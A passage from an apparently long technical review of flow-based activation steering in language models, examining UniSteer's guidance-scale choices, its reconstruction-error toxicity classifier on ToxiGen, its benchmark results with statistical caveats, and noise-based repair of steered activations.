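On FLUX, SteerFlow without its optional mask raised the background's similarity to the original from 14.5 to 23.0 decibels, compared with plain inversion. The match to the new prompt fell from 26.7 to 25.4. Part of the gain may come from SteerFlow's more accurate inversion, but a separate test with 140 images isolates the blending:

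| Choice of α | Perceptual difference from source | Match to new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 3.0 | 21.5 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 10.9 | 23.9 |
| Fixed at 0.9 | 40.3 | 26.6 |
| Cosine only | 31.0 | 26.5 |
| Time factor only | 24.6 | 25.3 |
| Both | 19.9 | 25.1 |

The cosine alone matched the prompt almost as well as a fixed α of 0.9 and changed the image clearly less. Adding the time factor preserved more of the source but weakened the edit. Raising the guidance scale also improved the match but preserved less of the source, though Dao and colleagues found that γ gave finer control and that very high guidance scales could introduce artefacts.

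In UniSteer's settings, the time factor would have little effect. With γ = 4.5, the value Dao and colleagues use for FLUX, the factor is already 0.90 at t = 0.4 and 0.96 at t = 0.5, so almost all the restraint would have to come from the cosine. Nobody has reported testing this on activations.

Wang and colleagues' mimic-CFG instead mixes the current velocity with its projection onto the average of the velocities so far in the edit. Despite the name, it does not compare the velocity with one computed for a null label, and the w in its formula is the mixing weight, not a guidance scale.

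### A different scale for each edit

Some edits need more guidance than others. In *Instance-Specific Classifier-Free Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion/Flow-Based Editing*, Atrash and Tirer (2026) measured how much choosing the scale for each image improves editing. They tested two methods on 700 images: DDPM-Inversion, which uses a form of inversion, and FlowEdit, which follows the difference between the target and source velocities without inverting the image.

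For each image, they tried a wide range of guidance scales and kept the one that changed the image least while keeping the match to the prompt within 2 per cent of its value at the method's default scale. They then trained a small network to predict both the change to the image and the match to the prompt, so a program could choose a scale without trying them all.

| Method | Choice of scale | Match to prompt | Perceptual change | Seconds per image |
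|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowEdit | Default | 0.274 | 0.258 | 6.8 |
| FlowEdit | Best of all tried | 0.275 | 0.147 | 147 |
| FlowEdit | Predicted | 0.270 | 0.173 | 14.4 |
| DDPM-Inversion | Default | 0.271 | 0.246 | 17.5 |
| DDPM-Inversion | Best of all tried | 0.271 | 0.158 | 154 |
| DDPM-Inversion | Predicted | 0.266 | 0.170 | 24.2 |

Trying every scale and keeping the best cut the unwanted change by 43 per cent for FlowEdit and 36 per cent for DDPM-Inversion, and the results matched the prompt almost as well. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because Atrash and Tirer chose each scale using the same scores they reported. Scales predicted by a network avoid this problem and still reduced the change by 33 and 31 per cent. In one FlowEdit example, the network predicted a scale of 4, compared with the default of 13.5.

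The predictor was better at estimating how much an image would change than how well it would match the prompt. When it ranked the guidance scales for each of the 700 test images, the rank correlations were above 0.98 for the amount of change but only 0.54 and 0.57 for the match to the prompt.

An activation editor could choose a guidance scale for each prompt in a similar way, but it would have to measure preservation differently. Image editors compare the new picture with the old one. A correct edit to a language model may change every word of an answer, so counting changed words would not show whether the answer kept its meaning.

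### UniSteer's search for a scale

Shi and colleagues raised the guidance scale in steps of 5 on all three language models and reported how the RECAST scores changed. Each response is scored on whether it meets every requirement that a program can check.

The best scale differed between models and changed with the number of requirements:

| Language model | Best scale with up to 5 requirements | Best scale with up to 10 requirements |
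|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | Fairly large | Moderate |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Small to moderate | Slightly larger |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | No consistent improvement | Small |

The two smaller models changed in opposite directions when the number of requirements rose, so the results give no simple rule for adjusting w. On RECAST-5, the largest model scored close to or below its original score at every guidance scale. Shi and colleagues suggest that editing can disturb a model that already follows the requirements, especially with strong guidance. The one-number example fits this explanation, because the edit moves an activation just as far even when the activation already fits the target.

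Chance could also explain some of the pattern. The reported scores are consistent with a test set of about 500 responses per benchmark, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points at a success rate of 13 per cent. Llama's best RECAST-5 score was only 1.8 points above its score without editing. Using the same prompts at every scale reduces the noise somewhat, but differences this small cannot establish which of the six scales is best.

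For Persona, Shi and colleagues also plot the strength of the "evil" trait against the coherence of the text. A judge scores each from 0 to 100. This curve is more useful for choosing a scale than the benchmark's main score, which averages the trait only over responses with a coherence above 40. Suppose a moderate scale produces ten coherent responses with a trait score of 60, while a higher scale produces four coherent responses that score 90 and six that make no sense. The main score would rise from 60 to 90, even though most of the responses had become useless.

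*Steering at the Source* (2026) uses the same kind of curve to compare places to intervene in a language model. Adding a vector to the whole residual stream made the text less coherent as the trait grew stronger. Adding it only to selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens, produced the desired persona with much less loss of coherence. The harm from a strong edit therefore depends partly on where the edit is made, and searching over guidance scales at a single layer cannot show this.

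## Classifying activations by reconstruction error

Shi and colleagues also use UniSteer to classify text. The classifier takes an activation from the language model, runs the flow back and then forward under each candidate label, and picks the label whose reconstruction is closest to the original activation. Changing the set of labels requires new wording but no further training.

If ã(c) is the activation after a round trip under label c, the score is

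E(c) = ‖a − ã(c)‖²

Shi and colleagues call this error the reconstruction energy. Both runs use the same label, whereas an edit changes the description between them. The idea is that the correct label should describe the activation best and so give the lowest error.

### Results on ToxiGen

The test used ToxiGen, a dataset that Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built with the language model GPT-3. It has 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, about half of them toxic. About 98 per cent of the statements contain no profanity or slurs, so a classifier cannot succeed by spotting such words. Shi and colleagues gave UniSteer one label for toxic content and one for non-toxic content.

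They compared it with three steering methods used as classifiers: LoReFT, which learns a small, low-rank change to the activations; representation engineering (RepE), which typically uses the main axis along which contrasting examples differ; and contrastive activation addition (CAA), described earlier. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

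| Language model | Measure | UniSteer | LoReFT | RepE | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Llama 1B | AUC | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 1.5B | AUC | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 7B | Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 7B | AUC | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.77 |

UniSteer matches LoReFT on Llama and beats it on both Qwen models. The other methods learned from harmfulness examples in UniSteer's training corpus, which does not include ToxiGen, so all four had to generalize to a new kind of text.

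Shi and colleagues do not say how many statements they tested. ToxiGen's human-checked test set has 940 statements, 406 of them hateful, according to *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025). If Shi and colleagues used that set, each accuracy has a standard error of a little over one percentage point, and UniSteer's leads of 5 and 8 points on the Qwen models are unlikely to be due to chance.

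The comparison does not include a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on activations. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), linear probes detected toxicity with 91 to 96 per cent accuracy on four language models. Those probes were trained on online comments of the same kind as the test data, so the figures are not comparable with UniSteer's.

### An exact solver gives every label a score of zero

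If an activation follows the flow exactly, backward and then forward under the same description, it returns to its original value, even when the description is wrong. For example, the activation of a toxic sentence can follow the "non-toxic" flow to a noise vector and return along the same path. With an exact solver, E(c) is therefore zero for every label, so the classifier can't use it to choose between them.

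Shi and colleagues give formulas that use the same flow in both directions, and they solve it with Euler steps. The scores that separate toxic from non-toxic text are therefore entirely solver error, apart from rounding.

Image reconstruction shows the same effect. In *EDICT*, Wallace, Gokul and Naik (2022) built an exactly reversible sampler for diffusion models, using the two-copy design described earlier. They inverted and reconstructed 5,000 photographs with a mean squared error of 0.015, with or without a caption, at both 50 and 200 steps. The image model's compression stage alone causes that much error, so the caption made no measurable difference to the inversion and reconstruction.

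With the ordinary DDIM sampler and no caption, the error fell from 0.030 at 50 steps to 0.023 at 200. With a caption and full guidance, it rose from 0.420 to 0.497.

Guiding only the forward run would keep UniSteer's scores above zero even with an exact solver, but this would not necessarily help it classify. In the one-number example with equal spreads, this guidance moves every activation by the same amount under a given label, so with an exact solver, UniSteer would assign every text the same label.

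### What the solver error measures

The solver error can still carry information about the label. With one step of size h = 1 − τ each way, the two Euler formulas combine to give

a − ã = h · ( v(a, 1, c) − v(a_τ, τ, c) )

This holds for any network. The difference in brackets is the velocity mismatch described earlier. *FreeInv* (2025) also traces reconstruction error in diffusion models to this mismatch.

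As in the one-step edit described earlier, the backward step of an ideal flow gives τa and the forward step gives the denoiser's prediction, so the score becomes

E(c) = ‖a − D(τa, τ, c)‖²

The label is used only in the forward step. The score is the squared distance between the activation and the denoiser's estimate of it, assuming the label is correct.

If the activations under a label follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the difference is

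a − ã = (1 − k)(a − m), where k = s²τ²/σ_τ²

At τ = 0.9 and s = 1, the factor 1 − k is 0.012, so the error is a small fraction of the distance to the label's mean. If both labels have the same spread, the label with the nearer mean has the smaller error.

If UniSteer does a full inversion in a single step, the round trip replaces every activation with the label's mean, whatever the distribution of the activations. The reconstruction error is then the activation's distance to that mean, so with the coarsest possible solver UniSteer is a nearest-mean classifier. This can work well if toxic and non-toxic texts have clearly different average activations.

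The next table uses an activation of 0.4 and two labels with means 0 and 1, both with s = 1. The round trip goes back to τ = 0.5. The table's figures come from the formulas, not from a language model.

| Steps each way | Score under the label with mean 0 | Score under the label with mean 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0400 | 0.0900 |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 0.0282 |
| 5 | 0.0023 | 0.0053 |
| 10 | 0.0006 | 0.0014 |
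| 15 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |
| Exact | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the number of steps eventually cuts both scores to about a quarter. In this ideal case, the second score is always 2.25 times the first before rounding, so the method keeps choosing the correct label as the steps get shorter, until the scores are so small that rounding errors hide the difference. Good accuracy at one step count is therefore no evidence that the score measures anything beyond solver error.

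Real activations vary along many directions, and the step count changes how much each direction contributes to the score. With one step to τ = 0.5, a deviation along a direction with s = 0.01 adds 4 times as much to the score as an equally large deviation along one with s = 1. With 15 steps, it adds almost 500 times as much. This change could raise or lower accuracy, depending on which directions separate the labels.

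### A linear classifier in disguise

With equal spreads, the difference between two labels' scores is

(1 − k)² · ( (a − m₁)² − (a − m₂)² )

The a² terms cancel and leave a linear function of a. In this case UniSteer makes the same kind of decision as a linear probe, with weights from the flow model.

The weights may explain why UniSteer does better than CAA, whose direction comes from the raw difference between averages, but nobody has tested this explanation. The factor (1 − k)² reduces the influence of directions in which activations vary widely. At τ = 0.9, it is about 2,000 times as large for s = 0.1 as for s = 1, so a large but noisy difference between toxic and non-toxic text has little effect.

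Shi and colleagues take the strong results as a sign that the flow has captured how activations are distributed under each description. The derivation supports a weaker conclusion, because a flow that had learned only the average activation for each label, with a sensible weighting of directions, could classify just as well. The ToxiGen scores therefore do not replace the missing checks on UniSteer's samples.

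The method is also biased when the labels differ in spread. Suppose both labels have a mean of 0, but one has s = 1 and the other s = 0.5. At τ = 0.9, a one-step round trip changes an activation by 1.2 per cent under the wider label and by 4.7 per cent under the narrower one. The method therefore picks the wider label for every activation except exactly 0, where the two tie. But the narrower label is more probable for any activation between −0.68 and 0.68.

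### Earlier uses of reconstruction error

Earlier work had used reconstruction error to classify images. In *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?*, Duan, Kong and colleagues (2023) used it to test whether an image had been in a diffusion model's training set. They inverted the image partway, took one extra step and stepped back, then measured how far the result was from the point before the extra step. Training images had smaller errors than unseen ones. On four datasets of small images, the error alone separated the two groups with an average AUC of 0.88, but this fell to about 0.70 on the much larger Stable Diffusion.

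*DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2023) fully inverts and reconstructs each image, then uses the reconstruction error to distinguish generated images from photographs. A diffusion model reconstructs generated images more accurately.

These results make it plausible that UniSteer's accuracy is real even though its score is solver error. They also suggest that if a round trip is more accurate for familiar inputs, the score may partly reflect how closely a text resembles a label's training examples, for instance in topic or style, and not only whether it is toxic.

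### Scoring with added noise

Shi and colleagues cite an earlier image classifier as the source of their idea, but that classifier computes a different score. In *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) add random noise to an image and have the diffusion model predict that noise given each label. They repeat this with many noise draws and noise levels, then choose the label with the smallest average error. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) and the experimental study *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) describe the same basic procedure.

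For a flow model, the corresponding score mixes the activation with noise a₀ and compares the predicted velocity with the true one:

E ‖ v(aₜ, t, c) − (a − a₀) ‖²

This is the training loss for one activation and one label. It does not depend on a solver, and it stays above zero because even a perfect network cannot determine the exact noise from the mixture.

In the one-number example, multiplying this score by (1 − t)² gives

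(1 − k)²(a − m)² + ( s²t(1 − t)/σₜ² )²

with k now taken at time t. The first term is UniSteer's one-step score for an inversion to the same flow time, so setting the noise to zero would turn one method into the other. The second term comes from the noise and grows with the label's spread. It removes most of the bias towards wide labels. With the two spreads above and t = 0.9, the noise-based score picks the narrower label for activations between −0.64 and 0.64, close to the correct limits of ±0.68.

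Li and colleagues' method is slow. Errors vary so much between noise draws that they use the same draws for every label and compare only the differences in error. Classifying one pet photograph by breed still took 18 seconds on a consumer graphics card. UniSteer's score uses no random draws, and with one step in each direction it takes two network runs per label.

Accuracy also depends on the amount of noise. In tests with a single noise level, Li and colleagues classified pets most accurately at an intermediate level. In *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025), Jeong, Uselis and colleagues used a flow model, Stable Diffusion 3, as a classifier in the same way and found it especially sensitive to the noise level. When it classified images made by an older model, its accuracy on some tasks was zero at more than half of the noise levels.

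To show why, they added noise to one image and regenerated it under a correct and an incorrect caption. When regeneration started from flow time 0.9, the two captions gave nearly the same result. The caption made a meaningful difference without erasing the original only when the starting time was between about 0.07 and 0.27. Using 5 per cent of the data to learn how to weight the noise levels raised accuracy on one task from 63 to 98 per cent.

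If activations behave similarly, a shallow round trip like the one UniSteer uses for RECAST would be a poor choice for classification. Shi and colleagues describe their classification round trip only as "short". Their listed settings cover the generation benchmarks but not ToxiGen, so the number of steps, the inversion time and any guidance are unknown. They also do not explain how they combine the scores of a text's tokens.

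A flow model can also compute the probability density of an activation under each label. *Flow Matching Neural Processes* (2025) describes the calculation, which inverts a data point all the way to noise, looks up the density of that noise vector, and corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space along the way. In the one-number example, the noise value is (a − m)/s and the log density is, up to a constant,

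−(a − m)²/(2s²) − ln s

This score accounts for both the mean and the spread, and a better solver makes it more accurate instead of driving it to zero. But it requires a full inversion for every label, and the correction for stretching has to be estimated when activations have thousands of dimensions.

### An experiment that would settle the question

If the solver-error argument is right, the scores under both labels should fall towards zero as the number of Euler steps grows. Anyone with a trained UniSteer model could test this by repeating the ToxiGen classification without guidance, using the same model, texts and inversion time and changing only the solver.

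A reversible solver would provide a sharper test of whether solver error separates the labels. Blasingame and Liu (2025), in *Rex*, developed a family of such solvers that reconstruct their inputs almost to the precision of the computer's arithmetic, and applied it to both diffusion and flow models. With one of these solvers, UniSteer's two labels should get almost identical scores, and its accuracy should drop to about chance. If accuracy stayed near 0.85, something other than solver error would have to be separating the labels, such as a difference between the backward and forward runs that the published formulas leave out.

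Running a nearest-mean classifier, a linear probe and the noise-based score on the same activations would show whether the round trip improves on these simpler methods.

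## How well inversion editing has steered language models in tests

Shi and colleagues tested UniSteer on five benchmarks, using three instruction-tuned models: a 1-billion-parameter Llama and two Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They compared UniSteer with the unedited model and with CAA, RepE, LoReFT and ODESteer. Like UniSteer, ODESteer moves an activation in several small steps, but it follows the gradient of a function that separates examples of a behaviour from counterexamples, and does not pass through noise.

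The four rival methods need a separate vector or module for each trait, concept or type of requirement, whereas UniSteer uses one flow model for each language model and changes only the text description. Shi and colleagues trained the rival methods on examples from the same collections as UniSteer's.

Running the five benchmarks on each of the three language models gives 15 tests. UniSteer had the best score in ten, tied with the unedited model for first place in one, and never came lower than third out of six. Its leads ranged from a fraction of a point to 23 points.

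### Persona

Persona has 20 questions for each of three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The model answers each question ten times, which gives 600 answers. The score is the average trait rating of the answers with a coherence above 40.

| Language model | Unedited | CAA | RepE | LoReFT | ODESteer | UniSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 19.37 | 67.33 | 33.67 | 20.76 | 16.60 | 72.03 |
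| Qwen 1.5B | 4.10 | 28.00 | 31.10 | 54.67 | 47.67 | 77.67 |
| Qwen 7B | 5.10 | 80.67 | 36.67 | 42.78 | 11.67 | 81.75 |

UniSteer beat the next-best method by 23 points on the smaller Qwen, 4.7 on Llama and only 1.1 on the larger Qwen, where adding a stored vector worked almost as well as running a flow model 45 times per token.

Shi and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but a similar experiment gives a rough idea of how wide they would be. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the same three traits in other language models, with ten test questions per trait. Their 95 per cent intervals for the difference between two methods extend 5 to 7 points either way, and would extend about 3 to 5 points with 20 questions. By that standard, the 23-point lead is clear, the 4.7-point lead is doubtful and the 1.1-point lead could easily be chance.

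Jin and colleagues also apply a stricter coherence rule from the original Persona Vectors evaluation, accepting a steering strength only if its answers average at least 75 for coherence. Shi and colleagues would count a set of answers that all scored 50, but Jin and colleagues would reject the steering strength that produced them. Shi and colleagues do not report how many answers they discarded, so the score of 77.67 could describe nearly all 600 answers or only a small part of them.

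Averaging over traits can hide failures too. Under the stricter rule, CAA averaged 64.0 on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen, with scores of 98.7 for hallucination and 89.9 for sycophancy but only 3.3 for evil. The near tie between CAA and UniSteer on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen could also hide large differences on single traits.

### TruthfulQA

Shi and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter judge model to assess answers to the 817 TruthfulQA questions. Higher scores mean more answers are truthful and informative.

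| Language model | Unedited | CAA | RepE | LoReFT | ODESteer | UniSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 63.95 | 65.27 | 63.80 | 70.08 | 72.50 | 68.01 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 54.40 | 56.73 | 54.99 | 73.90 | 63.89 | 71.37 |
| Qwen 7B | 85.91 | 81.53 | 81.99 | 83.96 | 87.71 | 90.80 |

UniSteer improved all three models, by 4 to 17 points, but ODESteer did better on Llama and LoReFT did better on the smaller Qwen. On the larger Qwen, three of the other methods made the answers worse, while UniSteer raised the score by almost 5 points. Its 3.1-point lead over ODESteer on that model is about two standard errors, if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples. UniSteer's training data contain no TruthfulQA questions, but they include other examples labelled for truthfulness.

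The meaning of the score is slightly uncertain. Shi and colleagues define it as the percentage of answers that are both truthful and informative. With 817 questions, 522 such answers would give 63.89 per cent and 523 would give 64.01, but the unedited Llama's score of 63.95 falls between them. They may instead have multiplied the percentage of truthful answers by the percentage of informative ones, which can give a very different result. If half the answers were true but evasive and the other half informative but false, the first calculation would give 0 per cent and the second 25 per cent.

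### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, created the concept-steering benchmark. Shi and colleagues used ten of its concepts with ten instructions each, so each score rests on 100 answers. A language model rates every answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The answer's score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

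If any rating is 0, the answer scores 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and three ratings of 1 give 1. Since no answer can score between 0 and 1, an average of 0.74 means that between 37 and 74 per cent of the answers scored above 0.

| Language model | Unedited | CAA | RepE | LoReFT | ODESteer | UniSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
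| Qwen 7B | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.68 |

Only LoReFT scores close to UniSteer. If half the answers score 0 and the rest average 1.4, a mean over 100 answers has a standard error of about 0.07, and the difference between two such means has a standard error of about 0.10. UniSteer's lead of 0.18 on the smaller Qwen is then a little under two standard errors. UniSteer leads by 0.08 on one of the other two models and LoReFT leads by 0.06 on the other, and both differences are within one standard error. Using the same instructions for both methods makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the test covers only ten concepts, and results can vary a lot between concepts.

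The judge's ratings are also somewhat uncertain. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original AxBench study had five people rate 30 answers each. The judge's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 between one person and another.

CAA's scores here look unusually low. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on another text-controlled steering method, reports scores of 0.322 for a mean-difference vector like CAA's and 0.777 for LoReFT on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The gains reported in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) imply that mean-difference steering scored at least 0.24 in every AxBench setting tested there, and that the paper's own method, which adds one fixed vector at one layer, scored at least 0.68. Differences between language models may explain part of CAA's low scores, as may the choice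 of steering strength. Shi and colleagues describe a search on validation data for RepE, LoReFT and ODESteer, but not for CAA.

### The missing comparison with a prompt

A user who wants a concise answer can ask for one in the prompt. Shi and colleagues do not test prompting as an alternative to inversion editing on Persona, TruthfulQA or AxBench. The unedited models score 0.00 on AxBench because their instructions don't mention the target concept.

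In the original *AxBench* experiments on two Gemma models, prompting beat every steering method. In the results collected in *DIAL*, prompting scores 1.049, well above LoReFT's 0.777. Prompting also works well for personas. It scored 77.0 out of 100 in a *DIAL* experiment on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Shi and colleagues used, though with seven other traits and a different scoring procedure.

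Shi and colleagues have therefore shown that inversion editing changes a model's behaviour, often more than other activation methods do, but not that it works better than adding a sentence to the prompt. It could still be useful if it allowed finer control than a prompt or improved results when combined with one. RECAST tests the combination, because its prompts already contain the requirements.

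### RECAST

*RECAST* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) took requirements from real responses and added them to instructions. A program can check some of these requirements, such as the number of paragraphs or the use of a keyword. The table gives the percentage of responses that meet every requirement a program can check.

| Benchmark | Language model | Unedited | CAA | RepE | LoReFT | ODESteer | UniSteer |
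|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECAST-5 | Llama 1B | 12.85 | 13.65 | 14.46 | 12.65 | 9.61 | 14.66 |
| RECAST-5 | Qwen 1.5B | 11.04 | 11.24 | 12.85 | 10.44 | 13.66 | 12.85 |
| RECAST-5 | Qwen 7B | 21.49 | 20.68 | 21.29 | 20.06 | 15.06 | 21.49 |
| RECAST-10 | Llama 1B | 5.62 | 5.82 | 5.82 | 5.22 | 3.61 | 6.83 |
| RECAST-10 | Qwen 1.5B | 5.02 | 5.22 | 4.82 | 4.81 | 5.04 | 6.63 |
| RECAST-10 | Qwen 7B | 10.44 | 10.04 | 11.45 | 8.84 | 9.04 | 13.05 |

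Low scores are normal on this kind of test. When Guo and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter Qwen on their own test set, it met all the program-checked requirements in 21.5 per cent of responses at the easiest of four difficulty levels and 12.5 per cent at the next. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25.5 and 21.0 per cent at the same levels.

The gains from editing are small in absolute terms. The percentages for UniSteer and the unedited models are all consistent with a test set of 498 responses. If the set was that size, the largest gain, from 10.44 to 13.05 per cent for the larger Qwen on RECAST-10, is 13 extra successes (65 instead of 52). On the same test, the smaller Qwen gained eight successes and Llama gained six. On RECAST-5, the smaller Qwen and Llama each gained nine, and the larger Qwen gained none.

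Whether 13 extra successes are convincing depends on how many successful responses the edit turned into failures. If it fixed 13 responses and broke none, the result would be very unlikely to occur by chance. If it fixed 40 and broke 27, a net change at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in seven. Shi and colleagues report only the totals. The edit improved results on all three models, which makes a real effect on RECAST-10 more plausible.

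In one successful example, the smaller Qwen had to write a bakery's promotional email that used the phrases "artisan breads" and "handmade bread" once each. The unedited email used the first phrase more than once and omitted the second. The edited email met both requirements and kept the requested warm tone.

*DIAL* reports a similar pattern on IFEval, another benchmark whose requirements a program can check. The researchers prompted six language models with the requirements and also steered them towards the same text. At the standard strength, steering improved the scores of five models by 2 to 12 percentage points over prompting alone. The sixth, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, scored 71.9 per cent with steering and 72.3 without. It also gained nothing from UniSteer on RECAST-5, so it may have little to gain from adding steering to a prompt.

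### Where in a response the edits act

Some requirements concern only part of a response, such as its opening words. Shi and colleagues examined whether UniSteer's edits reflect this. For the "start with" requirement, they computed a CAA direction d from positive and negative examples. They then compared the direction of UniSteer's edit at each token with d:

cos(a′ − a, d)

The cosine was clearly higher for edits at the beginning of the response than for edits in the middle or at the end.

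Adding one stored vector to every token would give the same cosine everywhere, so this result shows that UniSteer does more than add a fixed vector. It is weaker evidence that UniSteer applies the requirement where it belongs, because the direction d may partly encode that a token is near the start of a response. Any edit there might then align with d. Repeating the measurement with a description that does not mention the opening would test this explanation.

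The cosine also doesn't measure the size of the edit, so a well-aligned edit could be too small to matter. Editing only the response tokens cannot change the first word of the response. Shi and colleagues report this analysis for only one type of requirement.

### The search for settings

Shi and colleagues tried between three and eight guidance scales for each language model and benchmark but do not say whether they chose the scale using questions separate from the test questions. If they used the test questions, the reported scores are somewhat too high.

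Choosing steering strengths on the test questions probably has little effect on the Persona results. Jin and colleagues chose strengths on ten questions per trait and tested them on ten others. The average trait scores of CAA and of their own method differed by at most 2 points from those obtained by choosing and testing on all 20. However, their method's coherence fell below the required 75 on the new questions in three of nine combinations of trait and language model.

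On RECAST, the search could account for much of the gain. Suppose an edit has no real benefit but changes the outcome of 60 responses, each equally likely to go from failure to success or the reverse. The net change then has a standard deviation of about 8 responses. The best of six independent attempts would show an average gain of about 10 responses, close to the gains Shi and colleagues report. Results at neighbouring guidance scales are correlated, so the true bias would be smaller, but it could still be several responses.

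Shi and colleagues tuned most of the rivals as well as UniSteer, and those methods had the advantage of separate training for each target. LoReFT, the strongest rival on AxBench, barely changed Llama's Persona score, and ODESteer lowered the larger Qwen's RECAST scores. UniSteer scored at least as well as the unedited model in all 15 tests. For someone who needs many kinds of steering, one model that works fairly well for all of them may be more useful than a set of specialised modules.

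This flexibility has limits. UniSteer's training data cover every family of attributes in the tests, and *DIAL* argues that text-controlled methods such as UniSteer need newly labelled data for each new kind of instruction. UniSteer also wasn't compared with HyperSteer, a 2025 method that uses one network to turn text descriptions of many concepts into steering vectors. *DIAL* lists HyperSteer at 1.091 on AxBench with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, slightly above prompting.

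### Side effects and independent tests

Shi and colleagues limited responses to 256 tokens, or 512 for RECAST. They did not test long texts, conversations with several turns, or complex reasoning such as multi-step mathematics and planning. Small errors could accumulate over a long response.

Three papers from September and October 2026 cite UniSteer but test other methods. Jin and colleagues mention it as related work, as does *DIAL*. Yang and colleagues include it in a catalogue of steering methods, but not among the 23 they ran on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Without a released UniSteer model, outside researchers would have to train one before they could test the method.

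Yang and colleagues tested two of UniSteer's competitors, ODESteer and LoReFT. ODESteer improved the smaller Gemma model's AxBench-style score by less than 0.1, which is consistent with ODESteer's scores of 0.08 to 0.10 in the UniSteer tests. LoReFT made answers express the requested concepts strongly but also made them less relevant to the user's instruction.

Yang and colleagues also measured eleven side effects, including changes in fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusals. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than their main prompting baseline without causing more damage on average. For example, the learned method A-PSR raised concept expression on the larger Gemma by 1.30 points on the scale from 0 to 2, but the side-effect measures worsened by an average of 12 per cent of their ranges.

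This conclusion does not depend much on how the side effects are weighted. Yang and colleagues recalculated the average damage with a million random sets of weights. In 99.92 per cent of these draws, no method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects on the larger Gemma. Side effects generally grew with steering strength, and for most methods they were worse in other languages than in English. UniSteer could be an exception because its edits are meant to keep activations close to natural ones, but its published tests do not measure knowledge or mathematical ability after an edit.

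## Flow-based edits that do not use inversion

Some flow-based editors skip the backward run that inversion uses. GLP mixes the activation with random noise, FLAS and several related systems start their flow at the unedited activation, and the image editor FlowEdit follows the difference between two velocities.

### Mixing in noise and removing it

Because GLP takes no text description, Luo and colleagues use it to repair activations after ordinary steering:

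1. Add the steering vector to the activation.
2. Standardise the result and mix it half and half with a fresh noise vector.
3. Follow the flow from t = 0.5 to t = 1.
4. Undo the standardisation and return the activation to the language model.

The time grid has 20 points, so the program takes 19 Euler steps of 1/38 each. These steps are about half as long as those that were enough to generate activations from pure noise, because the run covers only half the path.

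Exact inversion cannot repair an off-manifold activation, because mapping the activation to noise and back returns it unchanged. Adding random noise instead hides part of the activation, and the denoiser fills that part in with typical values.

The one-number example shows how much the noise hides. If activations have mean 0 and standard deviation s, mixing in half noise and following the exact flow gives

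a′ = s/√(1 + s²) · (a + noise)

| Spread s | Share of the original deviation kept | Share of the result's variance that comes from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 20% |
| 1 | 71% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 96% |

Exact inversion would keep the whole deviation in every row. Losing part of it is useful when the deviation comes from an oversized steering vector. A push of 5 along a direction with s = 0.2 takes an activation 25 standard deviations from the mean, and the repair shrinks that push to about 1. The same push along a direction with s = 2 takes it only 2.5 standard deviations away, and about 4.5 of the push remains. But the repair also erases real details of the token in directions where s is small.

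Real activations probably lose less than the table suggests. Their coordinates depend on each other in ways that a bell curve leaves out, so a denoiser can recover some hidden values from the rest. The same half-noise treatment, without steering, raised the larger Llama's loss by only about 0.05. This small increase fits that explanation, but it may also be because the later layers make little use of the narrow directions.

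Better fluency alone would not show that the repair helps, because the repair weakens the steering vector, and a smaller vector also gives more fluent text with less of the concept. Luo and colleagues therefore varied the steering strength and compared concept scores at equal fluency. The repair gave higher concept scores in tests on 500 sparse-autoencoder features, three persona traits, and positive and negative sentiment. Luo and colleagues plot these gains but do not tabulate their size.

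In matched examples for the "evil" trait, a plain vector of strength 2.0 and a repaired one of strength 3.0 both scored 34 out of 100 for fluency, but the repaired answers were more menacing. In a sentiment test, the model with the plain vector continued "as a young child" by repeating "I was a very good student", while with the repaired vector it wrote about being fascinated by a story. A fluency of 34 is still poor, so at that strength the repair mainly increased the trait in text that remained damaged.

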